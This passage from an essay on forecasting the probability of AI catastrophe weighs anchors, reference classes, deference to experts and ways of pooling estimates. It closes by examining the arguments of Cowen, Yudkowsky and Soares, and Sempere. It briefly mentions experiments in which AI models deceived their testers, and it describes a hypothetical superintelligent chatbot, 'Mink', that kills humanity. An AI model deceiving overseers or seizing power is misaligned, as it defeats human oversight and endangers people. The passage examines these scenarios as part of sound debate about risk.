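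A change of wording alone can produce this effect. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several earlier experiments with 603 Americans. They asked some participants for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The two questions mean the same thing, but the median answer was 24% to the first and 15% to the second.

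In another question, participants were told that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, and they read part of a recommendation letter that described one applicant as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chances was 70% when the wording suggested two possibilities (she gets an offer or she doesn't) and 50% when it drew attention to the whole group of applicants. Both estimates are far above 10%, and a lukewarm letter is weak evidence for so large an increase.

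The effects were mostly weaker than in the original experiments. Wording made no clear difference to estimates of the chance that IBM would rise more than the other 29 stocks in an index, or to whether people would bet on it. But the bias may also affect people with money at stake. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) reports evidence consistent with the bias in prediction markets for economic statistics and in horse racing. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, the racing data covered 6.3 million starts, and bettors overrated long shots more in races with fewer horses.

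A survey question may already have pulled an estimate of AI catastrophe toward 50%, or toward 10% if the survey listed ten possible futures. Shrinking the estimate toward 50% could repeat that error.

Applying the same rule to every claim also produces probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose a person gives three mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%. If she moves each a fifth of the way to 50%, she gets 88.4%, 10.8% and 10.8%, which add up to 110%. She would then consider it fair to pay a total of $1.10 for three tickets, one for each outcome, that pay $1 if their outcome happens. Only one ticket can pay, so she would be certain to lose ten cents.

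The problem gets worse as the number of outcomes grows. Someone might estimate a 0.1% chance that the first AI catastrophe will happen in each of the next hundred years, which adds up to 10% for the century. If she moves each year's figure a fifth of the way to 50%, each becomes about 10%, and the total for the century is more than 1,000%.

She can avoid this by choosing anchors that add up to 100%, such as one third for each of three outcomes. But then her estimates again depend on how she divides up the future. With anchors of one third, the two unlikely outcomes rise to about 7.5% each, or 15% together. If she had treated them as a single outcome with a 2% probability and an anchor of 50%, they would have risen to 11.6%.

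Fifty percent is the right anchor for a two-choice quiz. It is also reasonable for someone judging a statement in a sealed envelope, since the envelope could just as well have held the opposite statement. Once she reads that AI will destroy humanity, she knows something about the claim. If she still starts at 50%, she should presumably also start at 50% for destruction by an asteroid, by a volcano and by a virus.

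### Which base rate?

A base rate avoids the arbitrary division of outcomes, but it requires a class of similar events. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* points out that most competitive forecasters start with such classes and that this works really well. The post uses two classes, species extinctions and events that killed a significant fraction of humanity. Which class to use depends on what "catastrophe" means, because history includes many wars and plagues that killed a large share of the people alive, but no human extinctions.

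People can find a reference class to support almost any estimate of the risk from AI. A passage on the political commentator Richard Hanania's website gives two examples. Humanity has survived all of the roughly one hundred major inventions since farming began, which suggests a base rate of catastrophe of about 0%. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent species, such as *Homo erectus*, has wiped out and replaced a less intelligent one, which suggests a base rate of about 100%. Contributors to LessWrong call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and recommend avoiding it.

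Neither record justifies a rate of exactly 0% or 100%. The two loan officers' rule, (d + 1)/(n + 2), gives about 1% for no disasters in a hundred inventions and about 93% for twelve in twelve successions. The rule assumes that every rate was equally likely to begin with, so these figures still depend a little on the principle of indifference. Moving a 95% estimate halfway to these anchors in log-odds gives 30% with the inventions and 94% with the successions.

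The dozen successions are also questionable as evidence. A species that gradually evolves into another disappears without anybody killing it, and all the cases come from a single family of apes. Broader versions of the comparison have problems too. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* describes the "second species argument" that humans control the world mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities and would lose control to anything that surpassed them. The list includes the objection that intelligence and dominance don't generally go together in animals, since insects are everywhere but not very intelligent. An essay in Noema grants that some species have driven less intelligent ones extinct but questions whether this happens "naturally".

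Agreeing on the reference class doesn't settle the number, either. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects rates for a class based on what intelligent species have done to other species. They include the share of the Earth's surface that humans use, the share of animal biomass made up of humans and their livestock, and the average decline of wildlife populations. The rates range from about 1 in 13 billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, while their weighted geometric mean, which gives very small numbers much more influence, is 0.0141%. Moving a 95% estimate halfway to the arithmetic mean in log-odds gives 52%, while moving it halfway to the geometric mean gives 5%.

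Another popular reference class is prophecies of doom, all of which have failed so far. *Memetic Judo #1* calls the argument from this record technically valid but weak, because it naively extrapolates a historical trend. The argument is even weaker for extinction, since nobody would be left to count a prophecy that came true. The record does show that people can be wrong about the end of the world, but it would be a better guide if it separated prophecies based on scripture from those based on, say, a known property of a virus.

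A person who can't decide between reference classes could average them. If she gives 90% weight to the comparison with inventions, at 1%, and 10% weight to the comparison with successor species, at 93%, her anchor is about 10%. With equal weights it is 47%, and with only 1% weight on successor species it is about 2%. The result depends almost entirely on the weight she gives to successor species, which reflects how far she thinks a superintelligence would resemble a rival species rather than a tool. The skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 forecasting project disagreed about much the same thing. Writing down the weights at least makes the disagreement explicit, but the base rates can't resolve it.

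### Deferring to other people

The remaining candidate is what other people think. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis argues that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one "epistemic peer", someone equally likely to be right. In his example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. They have heard all of each other's reasons and are equally good at judging trees. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, because he would have no reason to favor either of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, since the right answer can't depend on which of them you are.

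He compares this to taking several readings from a cheap thermometer. If people's errors are independent, the average of ten guesses has an expected error about a third as large as that of a single guess. If Adam gave his own opinion extra weight because he finds the leaf shapes convincing, he would be counting them twice, since his 80% already takes them into account.

Lewis recommends meeting in the middle even if Adam and Beatrice know only each other's numbers and have never talked. That is harder to defend, because they may have different evidence. If they both started from even odds and then looked at separate evidence, their combined odds are 4 × 2/3, or a probability of about 73%. If they started from 10%, because only a tenth of the local trees are oaks, then both found evidence for an oak, and the combined probability is 96%. If they had started from 90%, it would be 23%. So other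 people's estimates don't always replace the base rate, because combining them may require knowing it.

Yudkowsky has argued against this kind of modesty. He thinks people should use everything they know about their own reliability, including whether they have studied the relevant errors and practiced avoiding them. He says a modest person uses only the fact that she trusts her own reasoning, which is also true of cranks. He compares this to dreaming. People who are dreaming usually believe they are awake, so anyone who considered only how often that belief is correct would have to conclude that she had about a one in three chance of being asleep, even though people who are awake have better evidence than that.

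Yudkowsky isn't against deferring to particular people. He became reluctant to disagree with one colleague, Anna Salamon, after he overruled her objections to a project, spent two months on it and watched it fail. But he doubts that anyone can defer to people in general. Most people believe in God, and when Yudkowsky asked a defender of modesty why he didn't, the man refused to consider it. Yudkowsky argues that if modest people can make that exception, they are using their own judgment about when to defer, like everyone else.

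Lewis gives theism a probability of about 10%. He largely discounts the general public's belief in God, because people mostly haven't reached it independently. He also discounts philosophers of religion, who are mostly theists, because believers are more likely to enter that field. He gives weight to better-informed people's tendency to be atheists. These adjustments are sensible, but each is his own judgment. Lewis admits that working out whom to defer to can start to look like arguing about the question itself.

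Yudkowsky's approach also has an obvious danger. He acknowledges in *living in an inadequate world* that a sloppy thinker who looks for a reason to dismiss the experts will always find one. Lewis adds that even the most reputable contrarians seem to him to do better than chance but still be wrong more than half the time.

Much of the dispute is about how well people can judge their own reliability. On AI catastrophe, they have little evidence for judging it, because the more accurate short-range forecasters in the 2022 tournament didn't clearly favor either side. This supports Lewis to some extent, since a person who can't show that she is more reliable than those who disagree with her has little justification for ignoring them. But his method requires a group of peers, and the people who might belong to it disagree about AI catastrophe.

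He gives an example from the early 1940s. Someone asking whether explosives would soon become many orders of magnitude more powerful could have gone to experts on explosives, who would mostly have said no, or to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who would have said yes. On AI, one could ask the engineers who build the systems, the researchers who study their risks, or superforecasters. Moving a 95% estimate of extinction by 2100 halfway, in log-odds, to the median superforecaster's 0.38% gives 21%. Moving it halfway to the median AI expert's 3%, from the same tournament, gives 43%.

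Who chooses to join a group also affects its average estimate. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 100 put the risk at 50% and 900 put it at 1%, for an average of about 6%. If half of the worried people and 2% of the others go on to study AI risk, the new field has 50 worried members and 18 unworried ones. Its average is 37%, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

The wider public's average is not necessarily the better one. The worried people may have become worried by thinking about the problem, and in real life, studying it may persuade some skeptics. To measure the effect of studying the problem, researchers would have to recruit people regardless of their views, pay them to study the arguments, and compare their estimates before and after. The 2023 project came closest, but its organizers chose participants for their opposing views.

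Modest people can also distort the average they rely on. Lewis imagines that Beatrice would have said 40%, but publicly says 60% after hearing Adam's 80%. Charlie, who would also have said 40%, then averages his view with theirs and gets 60%. Their three original opinions average only 53%, and the result is higher because Adam's was counted one and a half times. Some people who publish estimates of AI risk have presumably read others' first, so the average may give too much weight to earlier estimates.

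### Why calibration data can't choose the anchor

Researchers can use calibration data to find an anchor for the questions they asked. If the actual log-odds that people's answers are right always lie a fixed fraction of the way from some value to the stated log-odds, that value is the anchor, and stated and actual probabilities agree there. In the 1977 experiment on causes of death, people who gave even odds were right 53% of the time, so the anchor was close to 50%. It was there because each question offered two answers, and someone guessing between two answers will be right about half the time.

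Now suppose people answered a different set of questions, about rare events, and were just as overconfident, with log-odds twice as far from the anchor as they should have been. If the anchor were 1%, events they gave a 95% probability would happen 30% of the time. If the anchor were 50%, such events would happen 81% of the time. In both cases, people who state extreme probabilities would be wrong far too often, so that finding alone isn't enough to choose an anchor for a new question. To learn the anchor for AI catastrophe from data, researchers would need outcomes from a class of comparable cases, and they would first have to agree on the class.

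The choice of what to move an estimate toward should therefore depend on what the moderated number is for. Someone correcting answers to two-choice questions should use 50%. An insurer or a weather forecaster with thousands of similar cases should use the base rate. For AI catastrophe, a forecaster can use base rates to show how her result changes from one reference class to another, as long as she doesn't present any one base rate as the neutral starting point.

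A committee that needs a number all its members can accept has good reason to average other people's estimates, because then no single member's favorite argument determines the number. It should adopt a rule for choosing those people before it knows their views, and collect their estimates before they hear each other's.

A person who wants to know what to believe, given that her argument might be wrong, needs to work out what estimate she would hold without it. Base rates and other people's opinions can help only if they don't depend on the argument she is doubting. If she reached 95% by comparing AI to a more intelligent successor species, she can't use the 93% rate from those successions as her anchor, and she should give little weight to the opinions of people who were persuaded by the same comparison.

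## Moderating on the probability scale and on the log-odds scale

People who agree on an anchor can still end up with very different estimates, because there are two common ways of moving toward it. Linear mixing takes a weighted average of the estimate and the anchor in ordinary probabilities. If p is the estimate, q is the anchor and w is the weight on the anchor, the moderated estimate is:

p′ = (1 − w)p + wq

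Log-odds shrinkage keeps a fraction a of the distance between the estimate and the anchor, measured in log-odds:

log-odds of p′ = log-odds of q + a × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q)

With an anchor of 50%, this is the formula that researchers use for extremizing, but with a factor below 1.

Someone who wants to move an estimate a tenth of the way to 50% could use either a weight of 0.1 or a factor of 0.9.

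| Estimate | Linear mixing, w = 0.1 | Log-odds shrinkage, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 95.0% | 99.975% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 98.4% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 12.2% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.025% |
| 1 in a trillion | 5.0% | 1 in 63 billion |

Mixing and log-odds shrinkage give nearly the same results for estimates between 10% and 90%, but for an estimate of 0.01% their results differ by a factor of 200. Log-odds shrinkage sets no minimum, whereas mixing with this weight and anchor puts every result between 5% and 95%, so someone who says one in ten thousand and someone who says one in a trillion both end up at 5%.

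### Worthless arguments and overstated evidence

Linear mixing fits the case in which the whole argument may be worthless. The formula for argument error is an example, where w is the chance that the argument is unsound and q is the fallback estimate. Anyone who finds a fatal mistake in an argument discards its conclusion, however extreme it was.

Log-odds shrinkage fits cases where the evidence is real but weaker than the person thought. Suppose someone starts at 10%, or odds of 1:9, and learns of two sets of findings. She thinks each multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 30, so she ends up at 100:1, or 99%. If the second set only repeats the first, she should have multiplied by 30 once, which gives about 3.3:1, or 77%. Because multiplying the odds adds to the log-odds, this correction halves her move away from 10% on the log-odds scale. It is therefore log-odds shrinkage with a factor of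 one half and 10% as the anchor.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the general result that if people exaggerate their log-odds by a factor of k, multiplying them by 1/k corrects the error exactly. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) uses a similar idea to combine two experts' forecasts. Its rule adds their evidence in log-odds with an adjustable strength, which the paper describes as "tempered Bayes".

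Both kinds of doubt can apply to AI risk. If somebody found a way to control a superintelligence, Yampolskiy's argument would lose nearly all its force, so a reader who doubts the argument should mix probabilities. The same goes for Narayanan's claim that the cost of data centers will restrain every AI. But someone might have reached 99% by counting a dozen experiments in which AI models deceived their testers. If most of the experiments used the same few models, her evidence has some value but she has overcounted it, so she should shrink her log-odds. A skeptic may have made the same mistake by counting ten failed predictions of technological disaster as ten independent pieces of evidence against catastrophe, when they all failed for the same reason.

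A person who is unsure how far she has overstated her evidence is partway between these cases. Suppose her estimate is 0.01% and she would say 50% without the evidence. She gives a 90% chance that the evidence is worth exactly what she thought and a 10% chance that it is worth nothing. On average, she should keep 0.9 of her log-odds, which would give 0.025%, but averaging the probabilities under the two possibilities gives 5.0%. Log-odds shrinkage therefore suits someone who is fairly sure how large the exaggeration is. Even a small chance that the evidence is worthless can move the estimate more than the rest of the correction does.

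### Averaging several people's estimates

Moderating an estimate amounts to averaging it with an anchor, so the same choice of scale comes up when someone combines different people's estimates. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) calls averaging in percentages linear pooling and averaging in log-odds logarithmic pooling, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. For estimates of 0.1% and 50%, linear pooling gives about 25%. Logarithmic pooling gives about 3%, because the odds are 1:999 and 1:1 and their geometric mean is about 1:32.

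The AI forecaster in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) answers each question five times, and occasionally an attempt fails, for example because of a network timeout. If four attempts give 95% and the failed one counts as 50%, averaging the percentages lowers the forecast to 86%, while averaging the log-odds lowers it only to 91%. The smaller drop is better here because the 50% contains no information. Even so, averaging log-odds didn't consistently beat ordinary averaging in the paper's results.

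*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong post, argues for averaging on the probability scale. If one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which, the probability of the event is the average of the models' probabilities. Averaging probabilities also keeps them consistent with each other. In the post's example, three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the probabilities gives every outcome one third, but averaging the log-odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. A reader suggested rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The author objected that the probability of one outcome would then depend on whether anybody had asked about the others.

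The case for log-odds is strongest when people have seen different amounts of the same evidence. One reader of the post simulated experts who watched a single stream of information and stopped at different times. Those who stopped later knew more and tended to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log-odds gave their forecasts more influence than averaging probabilities did, and was more accurate. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' evidence.

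Two examples from the same discussion show why the estimates alone can't determine which scale to average on. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. Averaging the probabilities gives about one in 100, which would make the ticket an excellent investment, while averaging the log-odds gives about one in 20 million. In the second example, the ten estimates are the same, but the outlier is right. The question is whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people calculate a one in 100 million chance from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid, and says one in ten.

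The choice can also depend on how a forecast will be scored. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) recommends choosing a method on that basis, and cites work by Neyman and Roughgarden that matches scoring rules to ways of pooling. Suppose someone would otherwise pick at random between the estimates of 0.1% and 50%. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 25% improves on the random choice by an expected 0.06 points whether or not the event happens, which is the most any forecast can guarantee. Under the logarithmic score, where the penalty for giving a tiny probability to something that happens has no upper limit, a forecast of 3% guarantees the largest expected improvement.

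Averaging log-odds has usually done a little better than averaging percentages. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for averaging percentages. Giving more weight to recent forecasts made a bigger difference, since without that weighting the scores were 0.130 and 0.138. Averaging log-odds may have the small advantage because it usually gives a more extreme result, which helps when a group's forecasts are too cautious, as they often were in the tournaments that produced extremizing factors above 1.

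Log-odds averages are also very sensitive to anyone who claims certainty. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines language models' forecasts, sets the pooled forecast to 0 if at least one forecaster says 0% and none says 100%. Under that rule, Narayanan's "literally zero" and Yampolskiy's 99.99% pool to zero, and adding 998 more people to the panel wouldn't change the result unless one of them said 100%.

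In the 2023 forecasting project, the skeptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Their average is 10% on the probability scale and 1.7% on the log-odds scale. The groups disagreed mainly about how the world works, so choosing between them resembles choosing between rival models. That favors averaging the probabilities, which gives 10% if each group is equally likely to be right about the world and neither has already adjusted its estimate for the chance that the other is right. Someone who gives the skeptics a 90% chance of being right would get about 2%.

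### "Dissolving AI risk"

The choice of average largely accounts for a well-known low estimate of AI risk. In "Dissolving AI Risk", a health economist who posts as Froolow put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, assuming somebody builds human-level AI. The essay was an entry in a contest whose organizers had put this risk at 15%.

Froolow surveyed 42 people from Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum about a version of Carlsmith's steps, then created 5,000 simulated respondents. For each one, Froolow drew an answer to each question at random from the real respondents' answers to that question, then multiplied the answers together. The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humanity has seen no aliens. They argued that multiplying best guesses hides a substantial chance that one of the factors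 is extremely small.

Froolow thought that estimates of AI risk had the same problem. If four steps each have a 60% chance and a fifth has 10%, the product is 1.3%, and even a 100% chance on the sixth step can't raise it. Low answers therefore affect the product more than high ones. Slightly more than half of the imaginary respondents put the risk below 3%, and about 5% put it at 50% or more.

The essay and the discussion under it contain several ways of summarizing this one survey:

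| Summary | Risk |
|---|---|
| Log-odds average of the answers to each question, multiplied together | 18.7% |
| Imaginary respondents, averaged in percentages | 9.65% |
| Imaginary respondents, averaged in log-odds | 1.6% |
| Real respondents' own products, averaged in log-odds | 2.3% |
| Imaginary respondents, averaged in log-odds, without the lowest tenth of answers | about 7% |

Averaging in log-odds tends to push results away from 50%. It raised the typical answers to the individual questions, which were mostly above 50%, and this produced the 18.7%. It then lowered the average of the final products, which were mostly small. Without log-odds averaging, the simulation gives 9.65%, close to the 9.74% you get by averaging each question's answers in percentages and multiplying the averages.

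Several readers objected that 1.6% isn't a probability anyone should bet on. Froolow had described the 5,000 results as worlds that humanity might live in. If so, the chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the results. About 7.6% of them were above 35%, and those alone put the mean at 2.7% or more.

An example from Froolow's reply to one reader helps explain the objection. Houses wired by an incompetent electrician called Smith have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, while other houses have a 1% chance. If Smith wired a tenth of the houses, 5.9% of all the houses will burn in a typical year. Averaging their risks in log-odds gives only 1.6%, and an insurer who based premiums on that figure would soon go out of business.

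Averaging log-odds is easier to defend if the results are opinions rather than possible worlds. But the imaginary respondents' results are nobody's opinions, and Froolow agreed that almost all the real respondents had put the risk above 1.6%. Random shuffling also gives outliers more influence. Someone who gives tiny probabilities for three steps affects only one of the 42 real products, but at least one of those answers appears in far more than one in 42 of the imaginary products. Froolow concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the answers to different questions are related. The result also depends on Carlsmith's steps being the right ones to multiply.

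Froolow replied that the choice between averages mattered less than the spread of the results. The spread can be useful. A homeowner who learns that her house has a 5.9% risk should find out whether Smith wired it, because she would sell or rewire a house with a 50% risk and do very little about one with a 1% risk. But until she finds out, her risk is still 5.9%.

### Where the choice of scale changes a decision

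The expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Raising an estimate from 0.01% to 5% therefore multiplies the expected loss by 500, while lowering one from 99% to 94% reduces it by only about a twentieth.

If the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe is 0.01%, the $10 billion program that would cut that chance by a tenth has an expected benefit of $1 billion, so it isn't worth the cost. Shrinking the log-odds by a tenth raises the estimate to 0.025% and the benefit to $2.5 billion, which still isn't enough. Giving 10% weight to a probability of 50% instead raises the estimate to about 5% and the benefit to about $500 billion, which easily justifies the program. The same weighting lowers an estimate of 99% to 94% and the benefit from $9.9 trillion to $9.4 trillion, so the program is worth funding either way.

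The $500 billion comes almost entirely from the anchor. With an anchor of 1% instead of 50%, the program's benefit is $11 billion, barely more than its cost. Anyone who calls a very low estimate overconfident and then uses the mixed figure to justify spending has to defend both the 10% weight and the anchor.

Mixing also hides differences between low estimates. The college graduates' median for AI extinction was 2% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds. Mixing would move these medians to 6.8% and 5.0%. That removes most of the effect of the format, but it would also remove most of a difference based on good evidence.

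Some decisions depend on quantities that aren't proportional to probability. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% a year and another at 0.1%, and each is equally likely to be right. Their ordinary average, about 5%, is the right figure for calculating next year's expected loss. But a constant 5% risk implies an average wait of about 20 years, while the experts' figures imply 10 years and 1,000 years, which average 505. For such cases, one reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* sensibly advised calculating the quantity that matters under each estimate and averaging the results.

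For people near the top of the scale, that quantity may be the chance of survival. Lowering an estimate of doom from 99% to 94.1% raises the chance of survival almost sixfold, from 1% to 5.9%. This matters to someone deciding whether to save for retirement, since she needs to survive to spend the money. It also matters to someone choosing between research projects, because a project that doubled the odds of survival would add about one percentage point to a 1% chance but more than five points to a 5.9% chance.

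## Humility arguments for high, middling and low estimates

Someone who can't settle on an anchor or a scale can't get an estimate from humility alone. People have started from the same premise, that nobody can foresee what advanced AI will do, and reached three different conclusions: that extinction is unlikely, that it is nearly certain, and that its probability is somewhere in the middle. Each conclusion needs a further premise about how to divide up or weigh the possible futures, and that premise doesn't follow from our ignorance.

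### Cowen's low estimate

The economist Tyler Cowen makes the best-known argument from ignorance to a low estimate in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023), which first appeared on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He argues that nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea what changes they would bring, and that nobody can predict the longer-term results of AI either. He recommends responding to predictions of doom with "radical agnosticism", on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He considers extinction a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine.

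As a series of premises, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radically new technology.
2. Every specific scenario for AI is therefore unlikely.
3. Extinction is a specific scenario.
4. Extinction is therefore unlikely.

The third premise is the questionable one. A story in which a particular company's system releases a particular virus in 2031 is unlikely however dangerous AI is, but many stories could end in extinction. Suppose there are 1,000 possible stories about AI, each with a probability of 0.1%. The probability of extinction is 0.4% if four of them end that way and 40% if 400 do, even though each story is very unlikely. Cowen would have to say roughly how many of the stories end in extinction, and a radical agnostic has no way to know.

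Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it'll be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless just because they couldn't say what would happen next.

Alexander tries three ways to repair Cowen's argument. Cowen might mean that few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, but that argument depends on a base rate he doesn't defend. He might mean that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possibilities, and so has a 1% chance. By that reasoning, people could make the alien starship less dangerous just by thinking of more things the aliens might want, such as uranium or religious converts. Or he might mean that an unproven danger should be given a probability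 of zero. Alexander compares this to doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

The starship is a good counterexample to the idea that ignorance is reassuring. It is less useful for deciding how worried to be, because part of the alarm comes from knowing that whoever built the ship is far more advanced than humans. Alexander thinks we know something similar about superintelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential Risk* made the related point that engineers can say a certain design of nuclear plant might melt down even if they can't foresee the whole history of nuclear power.

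Cowen has two other arguments that don't involve counting scenarios. One is that destruction is easier to describe than creation, so people who keep talking about the future talk themselves into pessimism. Unlike most appeals to humility, this gives a reason to expect error in a particular direction. But Cowen's explanation is that destroying is easier than creating, and if that's true, destruction may also be more likely.

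Cowen's other argument is that we can't keep things as they are. He thinks the unusually calm period most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so they will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and with AI they at least get something in return. This is an argument about what to do, and it could be right even if the risk were 10%. But it relies on his expecting immense benefits from AI, doubting that countries could agree to slow down, and worrying about a Chinese lead if America waits. He also cites fire and printing as technologies that turned out to be worth their dangers. Such predictions about AI are hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism about its future.

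Tyler Cowen never gives a probability of AI catastrophe. In an interview quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he says he has never been convinced that AI will destroy the world, but someone with an estimate of 1% or 30% could say the same.

In April 2023 he asked readers of Marginal Revolution (2023) for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is high. If the chance were 99%, 80% or even 30%, he argued, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. He had looked at several papers, and none came close. He asked readers what they would infer from such a gap in any other field, but granted that it didn't make the claims wrong.

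Cowen's demand for a refereed model is fair to make of anyone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 99%. The lack of one is a reason to trust that estimate less, but it doesn't make 1% the default, and Cowen didn't offer a refereed model showing that the risk is low either.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's high estimate

Yudkowsky and Soares also start from the premise that nobody knows what a superintelligence would do. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who expect to survive have usually imagined a pleasant future and then invented reasons for an AI to want it, neglecting the far larger number of scenarios in which the AI does something else. It adds that an AI would keep humanity around only if people were the best way to satisfy one of its preferences, and that this is true of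 almost no preference it could have.

Their argument can be put in premises too:

1. Nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would want.
2. For almost anything it might want, keeping people around isn't the best way to get it.
3. A superintelligence would get what it wanted.
4. People would therefore almost certainly not survive.

They support the third premise with a comparison to chess in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement. A person playing against Stockfish, a chess program, can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Similarly, they argue, the smarter an AI is, the surer we can be that it will achieve whatever goal it is pursuing.

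This works for chess because everyone knows that Stockfish is trying to win. With a superintelligence, the destination is exactly what nobody knows, so the comparison supports the third premise but not the conclusion. To get there, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to assume that if only a tiny share of possible goals leaves room for people, the AI has only a tiny chance of ending up with one of them. That would be true if AI developers drew goals out of a hat. If training favors some goals over others, the calculation is:

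odds of a goal that spares people = (number of such goals / number of other goals) × k

Here k is how many times more likely training is to produce any particular goal that spares people than any particular goal that doesn't. Suppose one goal in a million spares people. With that proportion fixed, the chance of getting such a goal is one in a million if k is 1, about 1% if k is 10,000, 50% if k is a million, and 99% if k is 100 million.

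These values are invented, but large values of k aren't strange. There are vastly more ways for a bridge's steel to lie in a river than to span it, and most bridges stand because engineers aimed for one of the rare arrangements that span the river. Critics of the book make a similar objection about AI. The blogger who put the risk at 2.6% argued in his review that training doesn't give an AI a random goal. Developers reward friendly behavior in many situations, and he thinks that even if this fails in some cases, it should work well against something as blatant as killing everyone.

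Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training is an unreliable way to give an AI the goals its developers want. Evolution selected humans for having offspring, but humans invented contraception. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, they also imagine in their book a chatbot called Mink, trained to keep its users engaged. Once superintelligent, Mink might find that it prefers artificial conversation partners, kill all the humans, and spend the rest of time chatting with AIs it has built to be delighted by everything it says. Alexander reports that they call this only "one minor complication" and go on to describe worse ones.

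They may be right about training, but then the high estimate comes from a theory of how training shapes goals, which people can test, at least partly, by studying existing systems. Someone ignorant of how training works couldn't be confident that k is small. If she thought k was equally likely to be 10,000 or 100 million, for example, she would put the chance of survival at about 50%.

### The humble 50%

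Alexander seems to endorse a middling estimate in his reply to Cowen. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it 50%, and that you need a specific case for any other figure. He doesn't apply this to AI, because he doesn't think he is totally uncertain about it. He put the chance of extinction at 33% in that essay, and in the 2025 book review he described his estimate as below 25%.

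Some people claim that 50% is the only humble estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Their argument also assumes that extinction and survival deserve equal weight. The principle of indifference can't justify that assumption, because the probabilities it gives depend on how the future is divided into possible outcomes.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, made a better argument for moderation in 2023, when he explained why estimates such as 80% made him uneasy. He gave reasons to distrust the process that produces high estimates, rather than deriving a number from ignorance. His first reason was that selection affects which arguments people discover and pass on.

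Counting the arguments on each side can mislead even a careful reader, who can't treat the count as evidence without knowing how hard people looked. Suppose 50 people spend a year looking for reasons to fear AI and find ten good ones, while five people look for reasons not to and find two. The worried side found 0.2 arguments per person and the other side found 0.4, so with equal effort the balance might have favored the other side. It might not have, since the best arguments on either side may already be among the twelve.

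Sempere's second reason concerned the community where many of these estimates circulate. People who work and socialize together can pick up each other's confidence along with their arguments, and a newcomer may mistake one repeated opinion for many separate ones. His third was that the case for doom involves long chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts. "Goal", for instance, may mean one thing in a premise about training and something stronger in a premise about seizing power. An argument with five steps, each 95% likely given the ones before, is 77% likely to be sound. If there is also a 10% chance that a word changes meaning at each of the four links between steps, the figure drops to 51%.

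Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes this complaint more bluntly, calling the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares "a daisy chain of thought experiments". In his review of the same book, Alexander grants that it's reasonable to object to chained assumptions, any of which might fail or take a very long time to come true. But he thinks it's hard to choose probabilities that give the full nightmare scenario less than a 5% to 10% chance of happening in the next decade. He treats this as nearly a matter of competence with probability, which seems too strong. The skeptics in the 2023 forecasting project may be wrong, but they were mostly superforecasters, who are competent with probability, and their estimates were far lower even for the whole century.

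Sempere's reasons justify putting less trust in an argument for an 80% chance of catastrophe than its supporters do, but they don't supply a fallback estimate. They also apply to people who aren't worried. Narayanan's argument that the cost of data centers will restrain every AI is shorter, but it too relies on imprecise concepts, "control" and "cost".

### The coin-toss objection

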